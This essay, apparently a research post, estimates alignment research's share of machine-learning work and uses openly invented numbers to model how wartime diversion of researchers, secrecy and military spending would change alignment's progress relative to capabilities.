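An estimate of how much alignment research a war would remove should start with how much there is. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to sort every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. Safety papers made up 0.3 per cent in 2019 and 8.3 per cent in 2026, though the last of that year's conferences had not yet taken place. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found a similar rise in its own set of papers, from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025.

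Only some of this is alignment research. The first study sorts safety papers into 17 categories, which include defences against deliberate attack and the risk of biological weapons. The categories closest to alignment are interpretability, alignment training, the supervision of capable models, monitoring, deception, control and two small theoretical or experimental fields. These make up about 60 per cent of the safety papers. If the proportion were the same in 2026, alignment would be about 5 per cent of all accepted papers. Without interpretability, which some researchers pursue simply to understand models, it would be less than 3 per cent.

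Other definitions give very different results. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that "safety and reliability" work made up 14 per cent of generative AI papers from the universities it covered and 20 per cent of those from the companies. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* defined safety very broadly but measured it as a share of all AI research, and found only about 2 per cent for 2018 to 2023.

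All these studies count publications, which probably makes alignment look bigger than it is at the frontier labs. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to compare OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by sorting their public research. A commenter pointed out that the labs rarely publish work that improves their best models, but many publish safety work. The study also undercounted Anthropic's alignment work, because Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate website.

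Head counts avoid some of these problems. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, and another 500 on non-technical work. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money for making systems more powerful. Five per cent is therefore a reasonable round number for published research, but may be too high for the labs' staff and computing.

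### A worked example with invented numbers

The following example shows how much military work would have to help alignment to make up for what alignment lost in a war. All its numbers are invented, but the starting share is close to the estimate from conference papers.

Suppose a country puts 1,000 units of effort into AI research each year, where a unit is a fixed amount of researchers' time and computing. Alignment gets 50 units and capabilities research 950. A war then draws 40 per cent of each into military work. That leaves 30 units on alignment and 570 on capabilities, with 400 on military projects.

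Some of the military work, such as a better test for deception, may still be useful to alignment. To return to 50 units, alignment needs 20 units' worth of such results, or 5 per cent of the 400 units of military work. This equals alignment's share of research before the war, as it always will when the war takes the same proportion of alignment research as of other AI research.

Secrecy raises the requirement. If it cuts the value of all alignment work by a quarter, the 30 civilian units and the useful military units must add up to 66.7, because three-quarters of 66.7 is 50. The military must supply 36.7 of them, or about 9.2 per cent of its work.

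The military might also take alignment staff faster than other staff, for instance if it wanted people good at finding faults in models. Suppose it takes 80 per cent of them while the military total stays at 400 units. Only 10 civilian units remain on alignment, so the military has to supply 40, or 10 per cent of its total, before counting any loss to secrecy.

| Invented case | Civilian alignment left | Share of military work that must help alignment |
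|---|---|---|
| War draws 40% of both fields | 30 | 5% |
| Same, and secrecy costs a quarter of the value | 30 | 9.2% |
| War draws 80% of alignment | 10 | 10% |
| Same, and secrecy costs a quarter of the value | 10 | 14.2% |

In this model, doubling the rate at which alignment research loses people does about as much harm as moderate secrecy. A government that wanted to protect alignment research could therefore help a lot by letting researchers publish, even if it exempted none of them from war work.

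A military budget would probably not reach even 5 per cent, the lowest figure in the table, without a deliberate decision. AI Forge, the Pentagon programme closest to alignment research, could award at most about 0.4 per cent of what the department wants to spend on AI infrastructure in 2027. The comparison is crude because the infrastructure money buys buildings and chips instead of research, and some military assurance work outside AI Forge would also help alignment.

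### Why the ratio may matter more

Alignment research has a deadline that depends on capabilities research, which the example so far leaves out by treating 50 units as the target. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI becomes dangerous after another 3,800 units of capabilities work. In peacetime that takes four years, and alignment researchers do 200 units of work before the deadline.

In the war that leaves 30 units on alignment and 570 on capabilities, the deadline moves back to six years and eight months if the military projects do nothing to improve general-purpose models. Alignment researchers do 40 per cent less work each year, but they still complete 200 units by the deadline because the ratio of alignment to capabilities work hasn't changed.

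If all 400 military units also improved general-purpose models, capabilities research would advance at 970 units a year. The deadline would arrive in less than four years, and alignment researchers would have completed only about 118 units by then. If a chip shortage instead halved civilian capabilities research and cut alignment research by a third, and military work again added nothing to capabilities, alignment researchers would complete about 267 units before the deadline, more than in peacetime.

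The same cut in alignment research could therefore do serious harm or none, depending on what the military work focused on. Alignment could also keep pace if much less than 5 per cent of the military work helped it. If half of the military work improved general-purpose models, about 2.6 per cent would have to help alignment to restore the old ratio.

The absolute amount of alignment research still matters in some cases. If a dangerous model is already in military use when progress stops, fixing its faults will take the same amount of work however slowly its successors arrive. Slower progress also gives researchers fewer new models to study, and some problems may not appear until models become more capable. The ratio matters little if war destroys so much of both fields that nobody is left to train new researchers.

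### What would settle the numbers

The starting share is the easiest estimate to improve. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* tracks the labs' staff and computing and keeps a daily archive of job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending has no separate line for safety. If the labs published the share of their computing that goes to alignment experiments, that figure would be more useful than another count of papers.

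The same job archive could give an early sign of how many people a war was drawing away. If advertisements for alignment researchers began to require security clearances, or stopped appearing while other hiring continued, alignment would probably be losing people faster than the rest of the field. The best evidence for computing would be how many chips the Pentagon claimed through priority orders, and which customers' work the cloud companies postponed to fill those orders. Staff lists would not show any AI agents that a lab moved to other work.

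To estimate how much military work helped alignment, researchers would have to read a sample of contracts and check whether civilian labs later used the results. Programme titles would be a poor guide, since "trustworthy AI" can mean either assurance or alignment. Researchers could also use the sample to estimate how much of the work improved general-purpose models, which determines whether the deadline moves.

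The loss from secrecy is the hardest to measure. Researchers could track how many alignment papers were published late or never, and how many outsiders still had access to frontier models. Perhaps the closest measured comparison is the First World War, when output fell by 30 per cent among scientists who lost touch with foreign research, though wartime secrecy could also cut alignment researchers off from colleagues at home.
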